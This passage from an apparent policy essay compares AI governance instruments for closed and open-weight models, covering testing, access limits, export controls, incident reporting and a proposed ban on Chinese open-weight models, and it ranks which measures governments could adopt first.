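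An agreement that includes China would therefore matter more than another among countries that already agree. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, lists US-China dialogue and the security of open-weight models among its priorities for the task force. Both governments have reason to fear criminals who use AI agents, so sharing warnings about attacks is a realistic start. Limits on training would be much harder to verify, because an inspector would need to know what a data centre is computing.

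### Which instruments fail against open-weight models

The table shows what each measure can still do once a model's weights are public.

| Instrument | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Can lead to better safeguards or a delay | Can warn defenders, but can't change existing copies |
| Restricting access | Works if the provider can identify users | Fails |
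| Waiting periods and limits | Work if rivals also comply | Fail for this model, and affect the next one only if its developer complies |
| Incident reporting | Developers can report what they see in their records | Depends on victims and the companies that host the model |
| Strengthening defence | Works | Works |
| International rules | Can bind developers in countries that join | Can affect future releases, but can't recall this one |

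The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as machines with serial numbers that inspectors can track. Downloaded model parameters can't be tracked this way, but the chips that run them can. Controls on chips could therefore limit how many agents a hostile group runs, though they would barely affect a criminal who rents a few machines.

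In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). A ban could protect agencies from models with hidden flaws, such as those created by poisoning. It would not stop criminals from using the same models to attack agencies, and it would take cheap tools away from defenders.

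### What to do first

President Trump said in November that he doesn't mind guardrails if they don't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). A government that shares his concern about falling behind can still strengthen defence and require incident reports, because neither delays a release. Other governments should also start with these two measures, because defence works against every kind of model and incident reports would supply the evidence that all the other measures lack.

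Testing before release is the next priority for the few countries that host leading laboratories. It should become compulsory for the most capable models, because a voluntary scheme works least well on the company with the most to hide. Testing adds only a modest delay if it starts while the developer is still preparing the release. Daws reports that Clayton may instead let industry leaders set up their own body for safety standards. That would draw on the people who know the models best, but it would risk the capture that Sacks warns about, so outsiders would need seats on the body and access to its results.

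The case for waiting periods and capability limits is less settled because it depends on how quickly models improve one another and whether rivals would comply, and governments have little evidence on either. Governments can prepare by agreeing on what would trigger a waiting period. A power to cut off access should be set out in law as an emergency measure, with a published standard, a written explanation to the company and an expiry date. A country without a leading laboratory can't use most of these powers, but it can still secure its ports, write reporting duties into its contracts with AI suppliers, and ask for early access for its defenders.
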